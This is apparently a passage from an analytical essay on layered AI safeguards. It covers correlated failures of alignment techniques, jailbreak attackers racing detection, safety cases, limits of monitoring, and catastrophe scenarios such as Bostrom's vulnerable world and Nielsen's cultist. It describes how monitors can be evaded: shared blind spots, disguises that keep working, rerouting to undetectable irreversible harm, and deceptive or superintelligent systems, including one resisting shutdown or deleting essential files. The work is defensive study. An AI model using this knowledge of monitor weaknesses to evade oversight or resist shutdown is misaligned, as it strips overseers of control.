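RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses. All three adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities, and they need someone or something to judge its answers. People can't reward a system for telling the truth about a subject if they can't tell what is true. Debate is meant to help with this, but Dung and Mai doubt it would work at every level of capability, since gorillas could not judge a debate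 between humans.

They conclude that relying only on these three techniques carries high risk. A technique with unusual weaknesses is often a better choice than one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the rest. In the three-layer example with a 2% common cause, adding a fourth layer that fails 10% of the time but shares the weakness leaves the total failure rate at about 2%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, reduces it to about 0.6%.

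Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case, for example, systems start to resist being shut down. They favour Scientist AI and iterated amplification because these have the fewest weaknesses in the table, and suggest that publicly funded projects could pay the safety tax that private companies probably won't. However, if the written analysis is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses rather than the two shown in the table, which weakens the case for it.

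Their other main proposal is to combine debate with representation engineering. Debate can expose early deception, representation engineering can cope with most of the other conditions, and only dangerous generalisation threatens both. But this analysis considers each condition separately. If a system became extremely capable and had also learned early to deceive, both methods could fail, debate because of the system's capability and representation engineering because of its early deception. The two conditions could easily occur together in a superintelligence.

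The ratings are judgements about whether each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, not measurements of how often it fails, and Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory. They leave out monitoring and other controls on a finished system, which they expect to be useful additional layers. Their findings therefore apply more directly to misalignment than to jailbreaks by outsiders, who would still have to get past classifiers and access limits even if every alignment technique had the same weakness.

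### An adversary who looks for the gaps

The Swiss cheese model was designed for accidents, in which the holes line up by chance, but a jailbreaker searches for the place where they line up. Some readers of Dung and Mai have objected that correlations between failures hardly matter against such an adversary, because an intelligent one can make several layers fail at once even if they would almost never fail together by accident.

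This objection is right about what test results mean. A stack that stops all but one in a billion randomly chosen prompts may still offer little protection if attackers can find the prompts that get through. In the chemistry and networks example, an attacker who knew about the layers' shared weakness would ask only about chemistry, and 3.61% of the requests would get through instead of 1.81%. Some defences also let attackers break the layers one at a time, as researchers did in a study cited by Alotaibi and Ahmed.

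But the example shows why diversity still helps against an adversary. When the two layers have opposite weaknesses, they let through 0.19% whichever subject the attacker picks. The attacker has to find a request that is hard for both layers, and there may be few or none.

A more pessimistic version of the objection is that a superintelligence would find a single weakness that no human had thought of, so the layers would almost certainly fail together. This goes too far, because it assumes that such a weakness exists and that the system can reach it. An extra layer can only reduce the number of ways through, provided that it doesn't interfere with the other layers. But the reduction may not be enough. Three garden fences are harder to cross than one, but a person with a helicopter can fly over all of them. Similarly, extra layers may make a superintelligence somewhat safer and still leave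 it far too dangerous to build.

### Which common causes can be removed

The best reply to the objection is that designers can look for common causes too, and remove many of them before an attacker arrives. Ghanem, discussing software that AI models write, defend and test, gives a useful list of six things that two models or checks may share: training data, an underlying model, a training procedure or vendor, tools and instructions, a method of checking, and the standard they check against.

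Shared tools and instructions are the easiest to fix. If one administrator's account can switch off every layer, the developer can split the permissions between several people. Ghanem recommends auditing configurations and planting harmless test attacks to see whether they get through every layer. A human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check, but the developer can avoid this by having the reviewer decide first.

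Shared training is harder to remove. Using a classifier from another company helps less than one might expect, because companies train their models on much of the same public data. Yang's results for judges from different companies are consistent with this. Ghanem also cites research by Goel and colleagues, which found that different models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models become more capable. As AI judges improve, adding another may therefore provide less extra protection.

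A different kind of check is more promising. For the faults they cover, fixed rules and mathematical proofs do not share a trained model's blind spots, but their coverage is narrow. Yang's rule list missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field it was not written for. Layers can also check different things. All the safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed tested worked on the same underlying model, whereas a physical limit on which computers a system can reach does not depend on how someone words a request.

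Developers can also make it harder to attack the layers one by one, by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request and by limiting repeated attempts. These measures bring the defence closer to the case in which success takes 1,000 attempts rather than 30. They work less well if attackers can obtain the layers and practise on them in private.

Some common causes have little to do with technology. If everyone who designed the safeguards overlooked a kind of harm, every layer may work as designed and still let it through. Ghanem proposes that the people responsible for the requirements review them, because checks against a faulty specification will not reveal the fault. A company under commercial pressure might also weaken all its safeguards at once. More layers under the same management would not help, but an outside body with the power to stop the system might.

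Nobody can be sure of having removed every common cause of failure. Showing that three layers fail together less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials of the whole stack without a successful attack, the same number as for a single barrier with that failure rate. Layering can make strong protection easier to build without making it easier to verify. To confirm Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion, testers would need about 30 billion trials without a successful attack, and even those would be weak evidence of how the layers would hold up against an adversary who tried something new.

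### Whether safety measures only postpone failure

Even good safeguards might do more harm than good, according to an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025). They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her to climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI, and set out four premises:

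1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect that doing something will make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

Together these premises imply that we should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible, and they challenge the reader to say which premise is false. They define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the jailbreaks of today's chatbots don't count.

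Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject the first premise optimists. Optimists have to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because if safety measures only make disasters rarer, a disaster will come later, when AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this claim. First, all safety measures depend on fallible "bottlenecks", such as programmers, regulators and the switches that cut the power. Second, near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve because it requires ever greater precision, while causing damage requires none. Third, if AI strengthens attack and defence equally, random fluctuations will sometimes put attack ahead, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be.

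Layered defence partly answers the point about the bullseye. Each independent layer with a 10% failure rate divides the risk by ten, so getting closer to perfection need not become much harder. But the risk eventually reaches a floor, because some causes, including the bottlenecks, can make several layers fail together.

Even with such a floor, the dangerous period might end before a failure occurs. Cappelen and colleagues allow that a superintelligence might ignore humanity. In a related criticism, Rory Svarc of Arb Research argues that another paper Cappelen co-wrote does not substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI systems will engage in destructive conflict with humanity.

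The second premise is plausible if only the power of AI changes. "Mitigators" reply that people can limit the damage, as a safety net would help the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible bottlenecks, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, much as anyone can throw a rock into a pond but smoothing out the ripples takes extraordinary precision. They add that mitigation might delay failures, or make their timing more variable, and that the later failures would do disproportionate damage.

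They do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They also concede that handles fixed to the rock face could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them to slow her fall, even though the handles would also help her climb higher. This is a large concession, because many proposed safeguards resemble handles more than chalk. A limit on what a system can reach, for example, makes a failure both less likely and less damaging.

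The third premise assumes that AI keeps getting more powerful while the safety measures postpone failure. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader, who had only skimmed it, objected that the main safety measure people like Yudkowsky propose is to pause or halt development. A pause stops AI from getting more powerful, so the premise does not apply to it. Cappelen and colleagues might agree, because they mention a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

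"Holists" object to judging safety measures by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. They classify holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but this example counts against the second premise, because saving the village makes the first failure worse and the overall outcome better.

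They reply that the example works only if we are certain the later attacks will happen anyway. With AI, an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one. Safety measures might also make AI look safe, which could attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner.

Whether safety measures save lives can depend on whether people learn from early failures and whether the measures prevent later ones. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one ten million. If the measures prevent the early failure but only postpone the later one, ten million people die. Without the measures, if the early failure has a 50% chance of leading people to prevent the later one, about five million die on average. If people learn nothing from the early failure, going without the measures adds 10,000 deaths. If the measures have at least a 50% chance of preventing the later failure,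 expected deaths are lower with them in both cases.

Other holists think an early failure may be too mild to learn from, or that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply to the first view that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make each later climb worse too. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks a bad enough fall would end all climbing. They find the appeal to AI's benefits too speculative, because a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. The fourth premise is hard to reject, but it applies to all the expected effects of safety measures, including any benefits people enjoy while failure is postponed.

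The single-failure argument is most convincing when all the layers of safeguards share a hidden weakness. The safeguards would stop the ordinary jailbreaks that might have alarmed people, and this good record would encourage the developer to release more powerful systems, even though exploiting the shared weakness could still defeat every layer.

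## Models of monitoring and response

An attacker who gets past every layer of a defence often still has a lot to do. Someone building a weapon may need answers to dozens more questions, and an AI system attacking a network has to work through a long series of steps. With monitoring, an attack therefore succeeds only if the attacker gets through and finishes before somebody stops them.

In the formula 1 − (1 − pq)^n, monitoring can lower n, because attackers who lose their accounts make fewer attempts. It can also lower q, because interrupting a successful jailbreak may prevent lasting harm.

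### What developers can watch and how they can respond

Besides a model's requests, outputs, internal activity and chain of thought, developers can monitor the hardware and computing power it uses, as Bengio and colleagues note in their 2025 update. This is useful because it doesn't require anyone to understand what the model writes. An unexplained jump in use is a warning sign even if every message looks harmless.

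When an AI agent causes harm, investigators also have to find out which system did it and on whose authority. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals to give agents secure digital identities, with a separate identifier for each running copy. They think it is too early to tell whether this will be practical on a large scale.

An alarm is useful only if someone or something responds to it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a range of responses, some automatic and some that need people.

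| Response | When it happens | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks the request and logs it | Immediately | The user can try again |
| The developer suspends the account, then bans it | After repeated suspicious requests | The user may come back under another name |
| A human reviewer reports the user to the authorities | After especially serious incidents | The user keeps any answers already obtained |
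| The developer retrains the model and classifiers against known jailbreaks | Every 24 hours | Somebody may already have used the jailbreak |
| The developer restricts access to the model | Within a month, if other repairs fail | Legitimate users lose access too |

The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for amateurs. None of these responses affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

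### The race between success and detection

Suppose that each jailbreak attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 2% chance of detection, that the two are independent, and that the first detection leads to a ban. About 97.9% of attempts have neither result, and the attacker simply tries again. The other 2.1% end the race. Since 0.1% of all attempts succeed, the attacker succeeds no later than the first detection in about 4.8% of races (0.1 ÷ 2.098). In general, if s is the chance of success per attempt and d the chance of detection, the attacker wins with probability

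s / (s + d − sd)

This counts a win if the same attempt both succeeds and sets off the alarm, because the attacker may already have the answer.

An attacker who can return under a new identity after each ban gets another chance to succeed before the next one. With 20 identities, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.952^20, or about 62%. Each identity lasts for about 48 attempts on average, so 20 identities allow roughly 950 attempts. The table shows how the attacker's chance of success depends on the number of identities and the quality of detection, with the chance per attempt still at 0.1%.

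| Chance of detection per attempt | 1 identity | 5 identities | 20 identities | 100 identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8% | 22% | 62% | 99% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 18% |

Making detection five times better helps about as much as cutting the number of identities to a fifth, but identity checks may be cheaper. Requiring a passport makes it much harder for one person to open 20 accounts, though it doesn't stop 20 people with real passports from sharing what they learn.

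The calculation also assumes that neither the developer nor the attacker learns anything between races. Later identities will have less chance of success if the developer patches the weakness behind each alarm, but more if the attacker can tell from each ban what set off the alarm.

### Barak's case for detection

With enough attackers, some will outpace the defenders. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detection matters more than prevention for the most dangerous uses. He cites his former colleague Butler Lampson, who used to say that alarms, rather than locks, keep burglars away from houses.

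Barak points out that a refusal doesn't stop a determined person. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon can combine public information, human help and partial answers from AI systems, so somebody has to find that person before they succeed. Refusal also works poorly when a question has both good and bad uses. If 90% of the people who ask a biology question have good intentions and 10% have harmful ones, the model may be unable to tell them apart from the question alone. An investigator who knows who the customer is and what else they have asked may do better.

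He also argues that detection shifts the advantage to the defender. An attacker has to win the "refusal game" only once but has to escape notice on every query in the "detection game". If a project takes 100 queries and each has an independent 2% chance of detection, the attacker has about a 13% chance of finishing unnoticed. With 200 queries, that chance falls below 2%.

These figures are too optimistic if a disguise that works once tends to keep working. If one attacker in ten has a disguise that the monitor never recognises, at least 10% of attackers will finish unnoticed, even if the project takes thousands of queries. Barak accepts that monitors have to withstand deliberate attacks, and he still considers prevention essential.

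Another advantage of detection, according to Barak, is that a developer can set a low threshold for raising a flag, because a flag doesn't make the model less useful to anyone. Investigating the flags could take a lot of work, since flagging one harmless user in a thousand would produce 100,000 false alarms among 100 million users. Barak suggests that safety may require more computing power for monitoring than for producing answers. He also worries about privacy, because governments could use the same tools for surveillance.

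His argument is strongest for long projects, but if one answer is enough to do the damage, the attacker has to avoid detection only once in this game too.

### Turning effort into a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues use monitoring and response in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on a model's inability to do harm from cases based on the measures that control it. Clymer and colleagues present the second kind, for an AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. Its hypothetical developer has to show that the expected harm from misuse of the assistant stays below a chosen threshold.

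First, the developer pays a red team, people with permission to attack the safeguards, to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long they take. Constant bans would interrupt this work and make the results erratic. So the developer just tells the testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account to their recorded time. A separate team estimates that delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

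The developer then has to judge whether this much extra effort would put people off. If a is the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t, the yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this model, safeguards stretch p(t) over a longer time. If an attacker would need 10 weeks to get answers to a set of requests from an unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards adds 30 weeks, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after 40 weeks. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

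Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year, and anyone who works for long enough has a 5% chance of success. If an unprotected assistant cuts the time needed to ten weeks and half of the people would work that long, we should expect 2.5 successes a year. If safeguards raise the time needed to 40 weeks and only two people would persist, we should expect 0.1. If the work takes 50 weeks without any assistant and only one person would persist, we should expect 0.05. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years.

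The estimate can suddenly go out of date if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, searching social media and black markets as real attackers would. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless. In the simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because the attackers still had a lot of work to do.

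This shows how a jailbreak can defeat every safeguard on the model without being fatal, but the figures are only examples. Clymer and colleagues call one month an arbitrary choice and the calculation a "toy model". The calculation assumes, among other things, that no attempt shorter than two weeks can succeed, that attempts are independent and that AI affects the risk only by saving time. They say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious enough inputs.

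The case also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so a government or a well-funded group of experts could do better. It works only if the assistant can neither cause large-scale harm on its own nor fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass its safety tests. A developer could not assume either about a superintelligence. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to make such a case when the harm is very quick or needs only a few requests.

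### The time condition

Monitoring prevents a particular harm only if detection and response together take less time than the attacker needs to reach the first irreversible step:

time to detect + time to respond < time to the first irreversible step

The developer in the simulation has one month for both and three months before the risk becomes unacceptable, so the condition holds. For a dangerous answer, the first irreversible step may be the user receiving it. But if the harm is deaths from a weapon, the irreversible step is the weapon's use, which may come months later, so the police may still have time to act.

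Defenders would have much less time to respond to a very fast system. At the speed MIRI imagines, a month's delay would give a superintelligence the equivalent of more than 800 years of thinking. Defenders would have their best chance to intervene during the steps that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as building things.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a version of this condition mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. In one of their examples, an AI agent that trades for a bank starts to drift towards a borrowing limit, which it will reach in 20 seconds. Monitors check the agent at regular intervals, and because each reading is unreliable, they need about 35 readings to be confident that something is wrong. At ten readings a second, detection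 takes 3.5 seconds, which leaves time to stop the agent. At one reading every 30 seconds, detection takes more than 17 minutes, and making each reading somewhat more accurate would still not catch the agent in time.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee argue that better detection helps with harm that people can undo, but that irreversible harm requires prevention. A bank can reduce a risky position after an alarm, but it may never recover a payment that has gone out. They treat such an act as instantaneous, so there is no interval in which to interrupt it. If irreversible acts happen at random at an average rate of Λ per year, the chance of at least one within T years is

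1 − e^(−ΛT)

If such acts occur once per century on average, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 9.5%. In the model, this figure is the same with one monitor or a thousand. The only way to lower it is to reduce Λ beforehand, for example by removing the agent's ability to make payments.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that nothing anyone does while the agent is running changes the rate of irreversible acts. They defend this by saying that the controller learns of such an act only when it happens. That is reasonable if there is no warning. But if the monitors notice odd behaviour on Monday and the bank suspends the agent, the suspension prevents it from sending a disastrous payment on Tuesday, yet in the model Tuesday's risk would be unchanged.

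Their definition of "prevention" is also broad. It includes a compulsory delay before a payment becomes final, because someone has to build the delay in beforehand, even though monitoring catches the bad payment during that delay. The practical advice is therefore less stark than the theorem. It is to put hard limits on irreversible acts where possible, and otherwise to slow them down enough for monitoring to work. Trading firms already set hard limits, using systems that reject any order above a fixed size before it reaches the exchange.

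Detection may make irreversible harm worse, because an attacker who finds one route closely watched may move to another. In an example with invented figures, Nagaraj and Lee raise spending on detection from nothing to a high level. As a result, the share of the attacker's effort that goes into an undetectable route that causes irreversible harm rises from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm through that route more than doubles.

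This happens because the attacker in the example has a fixed amount of effort and will use all of it somewhere. Clymer and colleagues instead assume that people give up when an attack takes too long. An amateur with a few free weeks probably will, but a hostile state may well look for another route. A developer that expects both kinds of attacker should close the irreversible routes before it publicizes how well it monitors the others.

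Nagaraj and Lee's result is about finance, but its mathematics of delays applies to any system that somebody watches and can interrupt. Their figures do not carry over to jailbreaks, because they chose them for illustration and did not estimate them from real systems. Their agent is also much simpler than a superintelligence. Two or three quantities describe its behaviour, and its misbehaviour shows up as a steady drift, whereas a deceptive system might behave perfectly until it was ready to act. Banks also have central points through which every payment or order must pass, but there is no similar checkpoint for a dangerous idea once a user has read it.

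Their result about shared blind spots depends less on finance. If N monitors have errors of the same size, and every pair of errors has correlation r, then averaging their readings reduces the variance of the error to a fraction

r + (1 − r)/N

of what it would be with one monitor. If r is zero, five monitors reduce the variance to 20% and a hundred reduce it to 1%. If r is 0.3, five reduce it to 44%, and a hundred only to about 31%. The other 30% never averages out, since all the monitors make that part of the error together. Nagaraj and Lee expect this problem when the monitors run on the same underlying model, much as layers with a common weakness fail together.

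Some behaviour may escape every monitor, however many there are. Nagaraj and Lee imagine a coding agent whose monitors count how many files it deletes but don't record which ones. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting the same number of essential ones, none of the monitors will react. Adding one monitor that records which files the agent deletes would help more than adding a hundred that only count them.

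### Whether a weaker monitor can judge a stronger system

Monitors may be much less capable than the system they watch. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster can see every move and still miss the trap. A superintelligence could likewise cause harm through actions that look harmless to people and to weaker AI systems. In the race formula, if the chance of detection falls to zero, an attacker with any chance of success and unlimited attempts eventually wins.

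Reading a system's chain of thought helps only while that reasoning reliably indicates what the system will do. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

A monitor doesn't always have to understand a harmful plan to stop it. A security guard who knows nothing about accounting can still stop someone from carrying cash out of a bank. Similarly, a simple program can detect an AI system connecting to a forbidden computer, even if nobody knows the reason. This works if every harmful plan has to include some step that the monitor can detect. It is reasonable to hope for that with a system confined to a few computers, but much less reasonable with one that millions of people use for every kind of task.

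The objection is also weaker for ordinary jailbreaks than for misalignment. If the system is aligned, the attacker trying to fool the monitor is a human, at least at first. The developer could use a second copy of the system as the monitor, which would be far more capable than the attacker. But the same trick might work on both copies. A jailbroken copy might also help the attacker disguise the next request, and the monitor would then face an opponent as capable as itself.

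Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has proposed building overseers that are both powerful and honest. The Scientist AI that Dung and Mai assess is one such design. It would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. An overseer with no goals of its own would have no reason to lie about its estimate or collude with the system it was judging.

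This would answer the objection if it worked, because the monitor would no longer be the weaker party. But an attacker might still deceive an honest overseer with misleading information. People would also need a way to check that the overseer was honest, which is hard if it is more capable than they are. Nagaraj and Lee have the same problem with their own monitors, which are also AI agents, and concede that they have only moved the problem of trust up one level. Removing a dangerous ability from the system's reach avoids this problem, because nobody has to trust a monitor to notice when the system uses it.

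## Scenario analysis: from a bypass to a catastrophe

An attacker who has jailbroken an AI system and evaded its monitors has not yet hurt anyone. The formula for repeated attempts represents everything that happens next as a single number, q, the chance that a successful jailbreak ends in catastrophe. Breaking q into stages lets us argue about each one separately.

### Five stages

For a jailbreak to end in a lasting catastrophe, five things have to happen:

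1. The attacker gets a usable plan.
2. The attacker gets the means to act, such as money, equipment, skilled helpers or access to other computers.
3. The attack works on a large scale.
4. The defences against it fail.
5. The survivors fail to recover.

q is the product of the five stage probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. The table uses invented probabilities for two cases. In one, a person gets a plan from the system and does the rest of the work. In the other, the person gives a superintelligence the goal and it carries out every stage itself.

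| Stage | A person does the work | A superintelligence does the work |
|---|---|---|
| A usable plan | 20% | 90% |
| The means to act | 10% | 80% |
| Action at scale | 10% | 80% |
| Defences fail | 20% | 70% |
| Recovery fails | 5% | 50% |
| All five (q) | 0.002% | 20% |

No stage becomes more than ten times as likely, but q rises about ten thousandfold, from one in 50,000 to one in five. If an outcome with many deaths counts as fatal even when civilisation recovers, the last stage no longer applies, and q is 0.04% in the first case and 40% in the second.

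The chances of success at each stage could rise together because they would all depend on the AI's broad ability. A person who is good at biology may be bad at raising money, and neither skill helps much with hiding from the police. A superintelligence would be better than the best humans at nearly all of these things, so the abilities that got it through one stage would probably help with the next.

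This also makes it easy to get q wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is very capable, with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five stages, and a 90% chance that it is much weaker, with only a 10% chance at each. The chance that it succeeds at all five is about 5.9%. Multiplying the average chance per stage, 18%, across the five stages gives about 0.02%, which is roughly 300 times too low. The error arises because success at the first stage is evidence that the system is the very capable kind, so its chance rises to 50% at the second stage and, if it succeeds again, to 82% at the third. A sceptic who lists many stages and gives each a modest probability will always get a tiny number, which may be far too low if success at every stage depends on the same unknown fact.

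People who expect catastrophe can make the opposite mistake, by treating a system's brilliance at planning as proof that it would get through the other four stages. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) try to prevent this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a "failure-mode analysis" of the routes to disaster. Their main sequence runs from a hazard to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, failed preservation or recovery, and finally a permanent outcome such as extinction, though they allow that steps may overlap or be skipped. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, because showing that a failure can spread is much easier than showing that humanity could never recover from it. They don't estimate the probability of any step, so their analysis lists what someone would have to show but doesn't establish whether q is high or low.

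### A world with a black ball

The strongest reason to think q could be high is that some technologies might make the middle stages easy for almost anyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

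Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. They need several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce, which is why only nine countries have them. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have realised the danger and tried to keep his discovery secret, but other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could have tried to ban physics research or confiscate all the glass, but probably only after a few cities had been destroyed. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to make.

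Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global cooperation problems. People's motives also vary so widely that there are always a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

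The number of people who would want to cause a catastrophe matters less than the number who have the means. Suppose one person in a million would want to, and that experts are as likely to want to as anyone else. If 30,000 people have the necessary skills, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of them would want to cause a catastrophe. If a jailbroken AI system extends the ability to 30 million people, we should expect about 30 of them to want to.

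How easy a destructive technology must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage one use does. Bostrom considers a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. He thinks it would make terrorism more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

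Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His bar for "devastation" is also well below extinction. It is met if 15% of the world's population dies, or if global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. A world can also stop being vulnerable if somebody invents an affordable defence. So his argument mostly supports a high q for many deaths, and only if the urn contains a black ball that AI would help people reach.

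### Nielsen's cultist and the objections to him

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute connects the hypothesis to superintelligence in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He calls the black ball a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. In his main scenario, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a very contagious, very lethal virus and help release it. Nielsen uses the scenario to go through the objections and doesn't expect it to convince anyone by itself.

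One objection is that developers will train their systems to refuse. Nielsen replies that armies, open-source groups and people who want the truth without restrictions will all want systems that refuse less. He also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

Nielsen says nobody knows whether such a virus is biologically possible, but he thinks there is a considerable chance that it is. He adds that it would be little comfort if a virus could kill "only" half of humanity. Some people object that the information is already in the scientific literature, and he answers that much of an outstanding scientist's work is putting together scattered findings. As AI systems become more capable, safety has to depend more on their refusals and less on their incompetence.

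Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that some people do want to end the world. This Japanese cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them well educated and some with scientific expertise. Its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons, and the cult's attacks killed dozens. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, the police found enough nerve gas to kill more than four million people.

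Aum is good evidence that people with resources and scientific training can have apocalyptic motives. But it is also some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because the cult had a plan and the means to act and still fell short of its potential death toll by a factor of many thousands. It failed at the third stage, action at scale. Aum lacked "apocalyptic competence", and Nielsen fears that a superintelligence would greatly increase the supply of it.

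Nielsen thinks the best reply is that even if everything in the scenario is plausible, people will prevent the catastrophe in other ways. They can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic material and use the police and intelligence services, and they will have superintelligent help. He agrees that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, and expects it to work for AI in the short term. He doubts that it will keep working, because it requires institutions to adapt as fast as AI improves. As a warning, he cites Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong, but we can't conclude much about AI from it without knowing how often this happens.

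### Why alignment may not be enough

Nielsen thinks the debate pays too much attention to whether AI systems will escape human control. In his view, the fundamental danger is the power that a deep understanding of reality gives whoever has it. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons, and he thinks people could not have had the benefits without the dangers. A superintelligence that looks for useful truths will also find dangerous ones.

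Nielsen adds that an unrestricted system is easier to build than an aligned one, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while people have to keep agreeing on what an aligned system should refuse to do. Even if every leading company aligned its systems perfectly, somebody else could build one that would help the cultist. He also argues that work on alignment may increase the danger. Training with human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, and its success helped to start a race towards superintelligence. In a postscript, he denies that he wants systems to be unaligned, but objects that people confuse controlling a superintelligence with being safe from one.

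If Nielsen is right, q is high for anyone who extracts a recipe for ruin, but the jailbreak matters less than the single-failure argument suggests, because it would be just one of several ways to get the recipe. A company that made its own model impossible to jailbreak would only delay the danger until somebody built or stole a model without safeguards.

That delay could still be very valuable. Removing safeguards from an existing model costs little, but creating a superintelligence might remain so expensive that only a few organisations could afford it, few enough for governments to monitor. Nielsen's claim that unrestricted systems are easier to build is much stronger if the parameters of the best models become public. Defenders may also be able to find a cure for some recipes first. Nielsen mentions a hypothetical engineered bacterium that some scientists fear could cause mass extinctions,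 and many of the scientists who were working on its basic elements have publicly stopped. This case was unusually favourable because only specialists could have continued the work, but it shows that people can sometimes recognise a catastrophic technology before they create it.

### Plans without the means

Nuclear weapons also show how far a plan can be from a catastrophe. Ted Taylor, whom Nielsen describes as the leading American designer of such weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb. After a book reported this, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, perhaps because the nuclear material is still hard to get.

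Sienicki and Sienicki discuss such bottlenecks under the heading "Why Intelligence Alone Is Not Enough", distinguishing intelligence from four other things that affect what a system can do. Agency is the ability to choose and carry out actions, which a model that only answers questions lacks. Resources include computing power, money, tools and human help. Authority is permission to make decisions for a person or organisation. Coordination is needed for many large undertakings, because they involve many people and machines.

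A system without access to a laboratory would therefore need someone to do the laboratory work, and that person might make mistakes, ask questions or call the police. These are real obstacles for a jailbreaker working alone. But Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat the four as requirements for every disaster. A system may have more technical access than its owners intended, or may influence someone with the authority it lacks. In a fragile enough network, a single action could also set off a chain of failures that continues without further action by the AI. For example, a power cut may disable communications, and this may delay the people trying to restore power.

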